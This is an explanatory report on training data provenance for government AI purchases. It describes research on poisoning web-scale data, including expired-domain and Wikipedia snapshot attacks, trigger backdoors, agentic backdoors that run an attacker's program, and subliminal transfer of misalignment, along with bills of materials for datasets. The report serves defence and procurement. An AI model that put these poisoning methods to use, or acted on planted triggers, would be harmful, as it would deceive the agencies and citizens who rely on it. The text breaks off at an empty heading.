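# Training data provenance attestations in public sector AI procurement

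## How training data reaches a government AI system

Training data provenance is the record of where an AI model's training data came from, who collected it and how they changed it before training. It has become a procurement question because governments increasingly buy AI systems built on a base model, a general-purpose model trained on a very large body of data, much of it copied from the open web. Anyone can publish there, so someone who wants a model to misbehave can plant text where a developer is likely to collect it (data poisoning). The agency using the model had no say in what went into it, but it can ask its supplier for evidence. That evidence could be a bill of materials (a structured, machine-readable list of a product's components, here extended to datasets), signed records of where content came from, or an attestation, which is a formal signed statement about the product or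 how the supplier made it.

Public buyers do not seem to ask often about the origin of training data. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) reports an analysis of thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah, in which 77% of provisions were standard boilerplate, 5.3% addressed transparency and 3.0% addressed cybersecurity. Some of the contracts span a decade or more, so a provision left out at signing can stay missing for years. The omission matters because an office that relies on a poisoned model may see nothing wrong in daily use. The model may contain a backdoor, which is a planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears in the input.

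Buyers also have reasons to ask about training data other than deliberate tampering, which is the subject here. MITRE (2024), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, advised that vendors should explain how they sourced their data so that buyers can assess bias and copyright infringement. Privacy is another reason. These questions have their own law and methods and are not covered here.

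### From the agency to the model developer

A hypothetical benefits agency wants an assistant that summarises case files and answers caseworkers' questions about the rules. It signs a contract with an integrator, a firm that assembles products from other firms' parts. The integrator gets its base model through a cloud host, which runs the model on its own machines. A model developer trained that model, partly on datasets from a curator, and the curator had started from pages that a web crawler copied. This arrangement is not unusual. *M-24-18* (2024), a since-replaced memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, listed similar participants: data collectors and labelers, model developers, infrastructure providers, system integrators and AI service providers. The agency in this example has a contract only with the integrator.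 Firms further up the chain owe the agency nothing unless their own contracts contain flow-down clauses, which repeat the integrator's promises.

The agency knows most about the data it supplies itself, which are the case files and the policy manual. When a caseworker asks the assistant a question, a program searches these documents and gives the model the passages it finds along with the question. This process, called retrieval, shapes the answer but does not change the model, and the agency can read every document involved. The agency may be much less sure which model it has bought. TAIRC's *A Minimum Viable Evidence Package for Public-Sector AI Procurement* points out that the model in the proposal may not be the system employees use, since a reseller may add moderation controls, an integrator may add retrieval or ranking components, and the agency adds its own prompts and access rules.

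The integrator knows those added layers because it built them. It may also have fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, such as a few thousand well-written case summaries. Fine-tuning changes the model, so these examples are also training data, and an attacker could poison them. But the integrator chose them and can list every one. Its knowledge of the base model is limited to what the developer has published and anything more its contract entitles it to. OMB accepts this limit. Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) reported that OMB told agencies the information they can get depends on the vendor's role in the supply chain, and that sources closer to the original developer generally have more of it.

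The cloud host may hold the complete model, a very large file of numbers called parameters, and can confirm that the file it runs is the one the developer delivered. But the file does not list the documents used to train the model, so the host is no better able than the integrator to identify them.

### What the developer knows

The developer knows far more because it ran the training. The first and largest stage is pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Later stages, including fine-tuning, train it to follow instructions and carry out tasks.

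The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the scale of training data in unusual detail. Beam, an open-weight model that Reflection AI introduced in November 2026, was pre-trained on 23.8 trillion tokens, of which 13.7 trillion were unique; the team repeated the material it valued most. English web pages made up 35% of the mixture, code slightly more, and scientific and technical text about 24%. At roughly three quarters of an English word per token, someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need nearly 80,000 years to read the unique part once. No developer has read all of its training data or ever will, so a developer that says it knows its data means that it knows the sources, the filters and the statistics.

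A developer may know only second-hand what its model was trained on. Arcee had another firm, DatologyAI, curate all the pre-training data for its Trinity Large model, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). DatologyAI also generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, which is text written by a model. About 6.5 trillion of those tokens came from rephrasing approaches, such as turning web content into questions and answers. A full record of a rephrased passage's origin would have to name both the original page and the model that rewrote it. Nobody can find the page by searching for the passage, because the two no longer match word for word.

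The developer mostly decides how much of this to pass on. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) sorts models into tiers by what outsiders can see. Users can reach a closed model only through the developer's service. An open-weight model has public parameters, but its training data and methods remain partly or wholly private. Developers of fully open models ("open source" in *OPEN-1B*) also publish the training data and recipe.

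The public description of a closed model's training data can be very short. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. In a summary for another model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic (2026) dates the crawling to between March 2024 and July 2026 and says that the crawlers may encounter most forms of publicly available online data. The benefits agency could not tell from this whether any particular site is in the mix. Other developers also disclose little. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual scoring of what AI developers disclose, the average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40, and companies were most opaque about their training data and training compute. The index added new indicators and companies that year, which may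 explain part of the fall. By contrast, Ai2 (2025), a non-profit research institute, released the full 5.9-trillion-token dataset on which it trained its Olmo 3 models. If the integrator had built on Olmo 3, the agency could in principle search the training data itself.

### What the curator and the crawler know

A curator turns raw web pages into a training dataset. Often the developer does this itself, as Reflection did. Its team began with 245 billion raw pages from third-party providers and from Common Crawl, a non-profit that regularly copies a large sample of the web and gives the copies away. Removing exact duplicates left 97 billion documents. The team then removed near-duplicates, applied rules about features such as document length, and ran classifiers that score text quality. Excluding non-English pages, which the team processed separately, the web material shrank from 111 trillion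 tokens to 9.7 trillion.

Most of the filters look for repetition and poor writing, and a planted page can be original and well written, so that number is not a sign of close inspection. The team had a language model label several hundred thousand of the 97 billion documents to train its main quality classifier, and software judged the rest. Reflection also filtered out harmful content and personal information, and other developers have similar steps. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), for a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, blocks web domains already known to be malicious, but this kind of block list cannot catch a bad page on a domain with a clean reputation. So the curator can say where the data came from and which rules it passed, but has only indirect evidence about what any one document was meant to do.

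Using datasets from several curators does not necessarily spread the risk, because the datasets may share one upstream source. *MobileLLM-R2* (2026) draws on three web datasets, Dolma 3 CC, DCLM and FineWeb-Edu, all derived from Common Crawl. The developers removed 11.6% of the tokens in their pool as duplicates, most of which were copies shared among the Common Crawl derivatives.

The far end of the supply chain is the crawler, a program that visits web addresses and saves what it receives. Common Crawl's October 2026 archive contains 2.16 billion pages, or about 371 tebibytes of uncompressed content. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) estimates that the entire collection exceeds 300 billion pages and probably 100 trillion tokens. For each page, the crawler records only the address, the time of the visit and the bytes that the server sent. It does not record who wrote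 the page, why they wrote it, or whether the site showed other visitors the same thing. Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) counts 2.14 billion pages from two weeks of crawling, including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. About a third of that archive therefore has no older version in Common Crawl for comparison.

The benefits agency thus faces two gaps. The first is that each firm in the chain passes on less information than it has, which contracts can reduce. The second is that even complete records from every firm would lead back to a crawler that copied pages from strangers, who aren't bound by any of these contracts.

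### Hashes and digital signatures

Nearly every technical form of provenance record relies on two cryptographic tools, one of which is the hash, a short value that a program computes from a file. With the common SHA-256 method, the value is 64 characters long whether the file holds one sentence or a terabyte of web pages. Changing a single comma produces a value that bears no resemblance to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to produce a different file with the same SHA-256 value. A hash can also represent a whole collection. A curator hashes each file, lists the values and hashes the list, so the final value changes if any file does.

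Checking a file against its published hash requires having the file, recomputing its hash and comparing the two values. Government buyers usually have only the published hash, so they can't check anything.

Reflection's team found exact duplicates by comparing MD5 hashes of each page's text. MD5 is an older hashing method that works well for finding duplicates, but it would be a poor basis for a security guarantee because researchers have long known how to construct two different files with the same MD5 value.

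A digital signature ties a record to a signer, who holds a secret key and publishes a matching public key. A program computes the signature from the secret key and the record's hash. Anyone with the public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that it has not changed since. Anyone who steals the secret key can also produce valid signatures. A valid signature doesn't show that the record is accurate, because a curator can sign a list that contains a mistake.

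### Identity, integrity and content

A provenance statement about training data can make three kinds of claims, which suppliers and buyers easily confuse. An identity claim is about which data the developer used. An integrity claim is that the data has not changed since a stated time. A content claim is that the data contains nothing malicious.

In the benefits agency example, someone adds a page about benefit appeals to a volunteer-run advice site on 3 March, and similar pages to other sites. The advice is sound, except that wherever a particular odd reference code appears, the text says the appeal deadline has already passed. On 10 March a crawler copies the page, and the crawl's operator publishes a hash of the archive file. In April a curator's classifier rates the page as clear and informative, and the curator includes it in a dataset and signs a list of the dataset's hashes. In June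 the developer downloads the dataset, recomputes the hashes, confirms that they all match and starts training. The developer tells the integrator that the model learned from this dataset and that the web pages in it have not changed since the crawl on 10 March, and the integrator passes this statement on to the agency.

The statement's identity claim is true because this was the dataset, and its integrity claim is true because no one touched the page after 10 March. A claim that the data contained nothing malicious would be false, because the harmful passage was there a week before anyone computed a hash. Nobody in the chain lied or was careless with the files, but the hashes could only show that the data, including the planted text, had not changed since they were computed.

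The records are still worth having. If an intruder had altered the dataset between April and June, the developer's check would have exposed the change. If someone exposes the advice site as a fraud next year, the developer could use the records to find out whether its pages were in the training data. But a claim about the data's content needs evidence from a person or program that examined the text and recognised what was wrong with it.

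Real archives already contain text like this. Common Crawl analysed 584,107 llms.txt files, which site owners write for language models to read, from its July 2026 crawl. A few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to take control of a model that reads them. A hash of the archive would be correct even with those files in it.

The same limit applies to the most thorough identity claim a developer has yet attempted. Donaghy and colleagues trained OPEN-1B, a small model with 1.6 billion parameters, so that outsiders can replay any step of the pre-training on ordinary hardware and get a bit-for-bit identical result. A single hash of the whole run shows that the model came only from the declared data and recipe. This rules out secret additions to the data. The researchers note that weaker statistical checks could miss such additions, because a backdoor can take only a few data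 points. But if one of the declared documents were poisoned, every auditor who replayed that step would still get a perfect match.

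## How open web data can be poisoned

For years, most research on data poisoning assumed that an attacker could already change the training data, and studied the effects. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski et al., 2023) examines how an outsider with little money could insert malicious data, and describes two methods, split-view poisoning and frontrunning poisoning.

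### Changing what a web address serves

Some image datasets are too large, or raise too many copyright and privacy problems, for a curator to distribute the images directly. Instead, the curator publishes a list of web addresses and captions, as with LAION-400M's roughly 400 million captioned images, and each trainer downloads the images from the original sites. The list stays fixed, but the owner of an address can change what it serves at any time. In split-view poisoning, an attacker replaces the content after the curator lists the address and before a trainer downloads from it. The attacker can gain control of an address without breaking into the site by buying its domain name after the previous owner lets it expire.

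Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets and found that the share of images on expired domains ranged from 0.29% in LAION-2B-en, which lists 2.3 billion images, to 6.48% in PubFig, a 2010 collection of celebrity faces. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought enough of these domains for less than $60 a year to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. That price covers only the domain names, and the attacker can't change the captions.

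Even this limited control can be enough to change how a model behaves. The researchers replaced 1,000 images in their own copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the total, and trained an image-recognition model on the result. In 60% of cases, the model misidentified a picture they had chosen in advance. Attacks meant to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as obscene worked more than 90% of the time.

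The researchers also bought six expired domains per dataset and logged the visitors, returning an error message to each. From the pattern of requests, they identified more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They found nothing malicious when they searched two datasets for signs that someone had already tried this.

By 2024, the curators of six of the datasets had begun to publish SHA-256 hashes of their images, and the most popular downloading tool could check them. A trainer who uses the hashes discards any image that has changed. This also shrinks the dataset, since websites often resize or re-encode images for harmless reasons. Of the 3.3 million images in the Conceptual Captions 3M dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets that came out after the paper's first release had no hashes.

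Split-view poisoning matters less for text because Common Crawl distributes the pages themselves, so everyone who downloads an archive gets the same copy. An attacker has to get malicious text onto the page before the crawler arrives.

### Editing a page just before a snapshot

Wikipedia is a tempting target for poisoning because anyone can edit it and nearly every developer uses it. Editors remove most vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots, which keep whatever an article contained when the snapshot was taken. Frontrunning poisoning means making a malicious edit shortly before a snapshot, so that editors correct it too late.

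Carlini and colleagues studied 18 months of past edits and made none themselves. They found that the snapshot process visited articles in a regular order, so they could usually predict when it would reach an article to within about half an hour. Roughly a third of corrections took longer than an hour. From this, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious edits into 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles. The estimate ignores bans and limits on rapid editing, so the real figure would probably be lower. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the highest estimate was 25.3%.

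The researchers proposed two remedies. Wikipedia could snapshot articles in random order, which they calculated would protect about 89.5% of articles if the process took 24 hours. Or it could hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but it is unclear whether the snapshot process has changed since.

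Wikipedia is also a small part of a modern training corpus. By the count of Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, it supplies 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a large open dataset that is mostly Common Crawl. They therefore looked at a way into the rest of the web, which is to post comments on other people's sites. To estimate how often a comment would end up in training data, they multiplied three probabilities:

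- 3.4% of the 181,857 crawled pages they sampled had a comment section.
- 71.9% of comments survived the step that turns a web page into plain text.
- 5.5% of the resulting documents passed the filters for format, language and quality.

The product is about 0.13%, or roughly one success in 750 attempts. To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Automated commenting software can produce that much spam. Programmatic advertisements failed completely because their text loads after a crawler like Common Crawl's saves the page.

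Graf and colleagues simulated these attacks rather than posting on live sites, and they used the filters of one open dataset. Spam protection on real sites might block many attempts, and another developer's filters might be stricter. Still, the quality filters removed planted comments at about the same rate as ordinary ones. Rewriting the data with a language model, as in the rephrased data behind Arcee's Trinity Large, gives only partial protection. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two thirds of the false claims.

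### The 250-document result

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the success of an attack depends on the percentage of training data that is poisoned. Researchers used to describe the size of an attack by that percentage, which made large models look safe, since 0.1% of several trillion tokens is billions of tokens, more than most attackers could plant. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, on training sets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions.

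Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that made the model write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce nonsense. The researchers measured success by how much perplexity, roughly the unpredictability of a text, rose after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but 100 documents were too few to create the backdoor.

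For the largest model, which has 13 billion parameters, those 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training data. It was trained on over twenty times as much clean text as the smallest model but was no harder to poison. Souly and colleagues point out that large models need fewer examples to learn, which may offset the smaller share of poisoned text.

The researchers found a similar pattern when they resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model to plant a second behaviour, switching from English to German. The pattern also held when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed.

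*SilentCall* (2026) supports the point about fine-tuning but found a different threshold. In 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model, a hidden tool-use backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when those made up 49% of the data. It usually did with about 1,000 or more. The attacker also needed enough clean examples, because without them the model misbehaved even without the trigger, which made it easy to catch. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. An integrator therefore can't assume that adding clean examples to a suspect dataset makes it safer.

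The figure of 250 documents applies to only one behaviour, producing gibberish, which is about the simplest an attacker could want. Souly and colleagues left open whether more complex behaviour would need more data. They also did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. In the language-switching experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly argues that the result makes poisoning of the data pipeline more plausible but does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data.

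### Whether the effect survives later training

The first direct test of survival came a year before the 250-document result. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models to be helpful and harmless, using clean data. They tried four attacks:

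- making the model produce gibberish after a trigger
- making it repeat its confidential instructions after a trigger
- making it comply with harmful requests after a trigger
- making it prefer one product over another, or believe a false fact, with no trigger at all

All of the attacks left a measurable effect except the one aimed at harmful requests, which safety training seems to have overwritten. The researchers also thought their models might have been too weak to learn that behaviour properly. The gibberish attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

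For a government office, subtle false statements may be a bigger worry than gibberish. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* summarizes a *Nature Medicine* study in which Alber and colleagues put medical misinformation into 0.001% of a model's training data. Harmful answers to adversarial questions rose by 4.8%, but the model's scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so a buyer who compared those scores would have had no warning.

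In October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reported the most serious behaviour so far. Hu, Hu and colleagues poisoned the pre-training data of a model that later became an agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. They wanted the agent to download and run an attacker's program whenever it met a trigger. All later training used clean data and had three stages, the last of which rewarded the agent for completing real command-line tasks.

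The backdoor survived with 0.1% of the pre-training data poisoned. When the trigger was one that can occur naturally in a user's request, the largest model (4 billion parameters) ran the malicious command about half the time in a single attempt, and at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The 32-attempt figure fell to 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 600 million. It was also much lower (10.5% for the largest model) when the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to plant where the agent would encounter it. On ordinary prompts, the poisoned models almost never issued the command, and their benchmark scores matched those of clean models.

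Hu and colleagues also tested smaller doses, and the results qualify the 250-document finding. The attack never worked in five training runs with 250 poisoned documents each. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter model issued the command on 1.4% of prompts. The full 0.1% dose amounts to about half a million documents. The low-dose experiments had only one run per setting, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but getting an agent to run a specific command evidently takes far more poisoned documents than getting a model to produce gibberish. The false appeal deadline in the benefits agency example lies somewhere between the two, but none of these experiments measured how many pages it would take.

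Evidence is mixed on whether larger models are more vulnerable to poisoning. They were in Hu and colleagues' experiments, but Graf and colleagues found the opposite after fine-tuning. Graf and colleagues trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before fine-tuning, the poison raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company from 52.5% to 71.5%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the gap between that model and an unpoisoned one was only 2.6 points. The largest model kept less than 15% of the effect, while the smallest kept about 40%.

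It is hard to say which trend would hold for a much larger model, because learning a mild preference is very different from learning a triggered command, and the two teams used different data and different later training. But a developer can't assume that clean later training will remove whatever the model learned from the web data.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking synthetic data

In all the attacks described so far, a sufficiently careful reader could in principle find the bad text, but this may not be possible when a model generated the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that was not in a strict numerical format, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining numbers. The copy's preference for owls rose substantially.

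The method passed on broadly malicious behaviour as well as a harmless preference for owls. A student model became misaligned after training on a misaligned teacher model's step-by-step reasoning, even though the researchers had kept only reasoning that was correct and looked benign. Neither reading examples nor asking other models to look for the hidden traits detected them reliably. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

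The main restriction is that the teacher and student must come from the same base model. Training on numbers from a version of GPT-4.1 nano changed other copies of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, a model from a different developer. A proof by Cloud and colleagues partly explains this. It shows that if the teacher and student start from identical parameters, one sufficiently small training step on any teacher output moves the student towards the teacher. The proof does not cover models with different starting parameters.

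Later work has broadly confirmed both the effect and the restriction. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeated the animal experiment on Qwen2.5-7B and got the same general result, with some differences in the size of the effect. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen models.

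Ordinary prose can also transmit a model's traits. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained student models on faithful paraphrases, and the students' preference for dolphins rose by 18 to 19 percentage points. The effect was about as strong when the text contradicted the preference as when it was unrelated. A developer that uses a rephrasing service would not find the trait by checking that each paraphrase is accurate. Knowing which model wrote the paraphrases and testing that model directly would help.

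According to Nature Asia, the Nature paper acknowledges that animal preferences are simple traits. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested a backdoor that made the teacher model answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French, the student model answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. In this version, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain much more information than the numbers alone and aren't included in an ordinary text dataset. In another version, the backdoor passed through the numbers alone, but that took 4.5 million sequences.

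Researchers also disagree about how far the effect extends. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a developer that updates all of a model's parameters may face less risk. The experiments of Dubiński and colleagues can't settle this because all their student models used LoRA. But LoRA is popular with firms that adapt existing models, so the effect would still matter to integrators. In the benefits agency example, the integrator might buy several thousand synthetic case summaries generated by a tampered copy of the base model it is adapting. Training on them could pass on an unwanted trait even if every summary were accurate.

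### Seeding campaigns on the real web

Outside the laboratory, the best-known attempt to feed content to AI systems is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages and attract few human readers. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on false claims from the network in March 2025 and reported that the chatbots repeated them about a third of the time. Alyukov and colleagues (2025), in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*, found that only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, mostly on subjects that reliable outlets had barely covered. They saw little sign of successful manipulation and concluded that the chatbots were filling gaps in the available information.

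Neither study shows that the articles changed a model through training. Many chatbots search the live web, so a false article can affect an answer within hours of publication, and the effect ends when the search tool stops returning the article. Influence through training takes months, because the developer has to collect the page and train a model on it. That influence then stays in the model's parameters even if the website is later blocked.

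Asking the same question with search turned off helps distinguish false claims learned in training from those found through search. If the false claim disappears, it probably came from search. A link to an article newer than the training data also suggests search. The benefits agency's assistant retrieves passages only from the agency's own documents, so a campaign like Pravda could reach it only through training, unless someone turns on web search.

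### What researchers have shown on frontier models

No published experiment has planted a backdoor in a frontier model through the open web. The study by Souly and colleagues was the largest pre-training poisoning experiment when it was published, and its biggest model had 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens. The 2026 experiments with web data used smaller models. Beam's pre-training run was about 90 times as long.

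Direct evidence exists for some commercial models, but only for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues planted backdoors in GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service, and Cloud and colleagues' number experiments worked on GPT-4.1. In both cases the researchers chose the fine-tuning data, as a dishonest data supplier might. Someone who posts pages on the web and hopes a developer collects them has far less control. Both models are also now well behind the most capable ones.

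Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable as the small models they tested, because attack success rose with model size and showed no sign of levelling off. They acknowledge that this is an extrapolation. Many developers now add a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning that concentrates on high-quality data, and its effect on planted behaviour is unknown. Graf and colleagues' results would support more optimism, at least about mild biases.

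Zhang and colleagues proposed that developers could plant harmless backdoors in their own large training runs and check whether the backdoors survive. Without such tests, the lack of reported cases is only weak reassurance, because the poisoned models in these experiments behaved normally on ordinary prompts and outsiders can't search the training data of most frontier models for planted text.

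## What a dataset bill of materials records

A buyer that can't search a model's training data can still ask for a list of the datasets in it. The software industry already makes similar lists, called software bills of materials (SBOMs), which record a program's components in a file that a computer can search. Most programs contain many components that other people wrote, and when someone finds a flaw in one, every organisation running the program needs to know whether the flaw affects it. *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with 17 partner organisations, explains that an SBOM should let a buyer rule out a newly reported flaw if the affected component isn't on the list.

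An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to a software bill of materials, and the part that covers datasets is the dataset bill of materials. CISA argued in 2023 that AI models and their data belong in software bills of materials because AI is software, according to *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a policy memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank. But the existing formats left out much of what matters about a model. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) points to the quality and lineage of the training data, and to the cycles of pre-training, fine-tuning and redeployment that complicate a model's history.

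### The G7's minimum elements

The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the concept. In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, made up of national cybersecurity agencies, followed it with a detailed list, *Software Bill of Materials for AI: Minimum Elements*. The list has 50 elements in seven clusters:

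- metadata about the bill of materials itself, such as its author, date and signature (10 elements)
- the AI system as a whole, including its components and data flows (9)
- the models in it, including their versions, hashes and training methods (13)
- the datasets (10)
- the infrastructure, meaning the software and hardware that run the system (2)
- security properties, such as controls and certifications (4)
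- key performance indicators for security and operations (2)

The working group states that the minimum elements "are not mandatory" and create no requirements, standards or legislation. It also states that a bill of materials is not enough by itself to improve security. Buyers need to connect it to other tools, such as vulnerability scanners and security advisories, because a list of components is most useful when one of them turns out to be bad.

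The dataset cluster covers data from a model's whole life cycle, so it includes fine-tuning and evaluation data as well as pre-training data. Its ten elements are:

- name: the words that publicly identify the dataset
- description: what the developer used the dataset for, such as pre-training or evaluation, and possibly whether it is public or private
- content: the subject matter and format, such as financial data or images
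- identifier: a web address or similar reference that points to this dataset and no other
- hash: a hash of the dataset file
- provenance: who created the dataset, where the data came from, and how people collected, processed and labelled it (for synthetic data, how they generated it)
- statistical properties: figures such as averages and ranges, where relevant
- sensitivity: whether the dataset contains personal, copyrighted, sensitive or national security data
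- dependency relationship: the software that the creators used to build and maintain the dataset, and any other dataset from which it largely derives
- licence: a link to the terms of use

Most of the information relevant to data poisoning falls under provenance, a single element that must cover the sources, the collection method and every processing step. The working group does not specify how detailed this entry should be, and it includes no element for a dataset's version or date, although it includes both for models. None of the ten elements records whether anyone checked for malicious content. The security cluster comes closest, because its examples of security controls include measures to curate training data.

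### Dataset fields in SPDX and CycloneDX

The G7 list does not prescribe a file format. The two formats in common use are SPDX, a Linux Foundation project, and CycloneDX, which began in OWASP, a software security community. Both were first used to describe software and later added support for datasets.

SPDX 3 has a separate profile for datasets. According to SPDX's *Dataset*, it covers how a dataset was prepared, its characteristics and how to access it. The profile's conformance rules require each dataset to have exactly one declared licence, which its publisher states, and exactly one concluded licence, which the record's author believes applies. Another field gives the type of data, such as images or text. Under SPDX, a dataset record should also include versions and sources, so it can hold the version information that the G7 list lacks. An earlier version of SPDX became an international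 standard in 2021, and ISO, the international standards body, has a draft standard for SPDX 3 that includes the dataset profile.

CycloneDX has looser rules. In version 1.6, a developer can describe a dataset directly inside a model's entry, and the only required field is the type of data, so a valid description could consist of the single word "dataset". The optional fields include a name, a description, a web address, any sensitive data, and the people responsible for the dataset, but none is dedicated to a hash or a collection method.

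A developer can instead list the dataset as a separate component and link the model to it, which allows more detail. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives an example for a text-to-speech model, in which the dataset entry has a publisher, a name, a web address and the classification "public", but no hash, and its version is "SNAPSHOT". A buyer who copied this example into a tender would receive a well-formed file that doesn't identify the snapshot the developer used. Radanliev, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising artificial intelligence bills of materials for verifiable AI provenance*, extended an earlier version of CycloneDX with a field for training data sources and several hashes, but these additions are not part of the standard.

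Neither format can ensure that the information a supplier gives is true. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) notes that the standard defines no mechanism for verifying that a bill of materials is accurate or complete. The standard does let the author declare whether a list is complete, incomplete or of unknown completeness, which at least gives the buyer a definite statement to rely on. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) compared both formats with the fields of an AI security framework and found that they do not yet explicitly provide for AI security evidence, such as the results of probing a running model.

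An agency that wants dataset records needs to ask for them by name, because a request for only an "SBOM" may produce nothing about data. The general minimum elements that CISA and its partners published in July 2026 apply to AI software, but they add no elements for AI and refer readers to the G7 list. They define a component's hash as the hash of an executable file, and they allow SBOM authors to leave out files that aren't code. In the benefits agency example, the integrator could meet them with a full list of the assistant's software packages and no mention of training data.

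### A worked example

The table below fills in the ten G7 elements for Common Crawl's August 2026 archive, assuming a developer used the whole archive for pre-training. Common Crawl did not write these entries, but a supplier could write something similar.

| Element | Possible entry | What a buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Common Crawl August 2026 archive | Which release the developer used |
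| Description | Public dataset for pre-training | The data shaped the base model, not just the integrator's additions |
| Content | Saved copies of web pages | Strangers wrote the material |
| Identifier | The archive's web address | Where a specialist could get the same copy |
| Hash | One SHA-256 value for the list of archive files | Very little, unless someone downloads the archive and recomputes the value |
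| Provenance | Common Crawl collected the pages in two weeks of crawling; no labelling | A planted page must have been online during those two weeks |
| Statistical properties | 2.14 billion pages, including 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited | About a third of the pages have no older copy for comparison |
| Sensitivity | Freely accessible; may include personal and copyrighted material | Possible privacy and copyright problems |
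| Dependency relationship | Crawling software; no parent dataset | The trail ends at the crawler |
| Licence | Common Crawl's terms of use | The conditions for using the archive, though not for every page in it |

The provenance entry helps most against poisoning because it includes dates. Suppose investigators discover that an attacker first published false pages about benefit appeals in October 2026. An agency whose supplier trained only on this archive would know that the pages can't be in the data. The dates are less helpful when they cover a longer period. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 gives a crawling period of 28 months, which would not rule out most newly discovered campaigns from those years.

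If researchers report that someone tampered with a particular release of a dataset, a buyer can use the name and identifier to check whether the bill of materials lists that release, much as it would for a software library. Bills of materials work best for this kind of incident.

Developers rarely train on a raw archive, so a real entry would usually describe a filtered version. The dependency relationship would then matter because, without it, a buyer might mistake MobileLLM-R2's three web datasets for independent sources, when all three came from Common Crawl.

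### One entry for billions of pages

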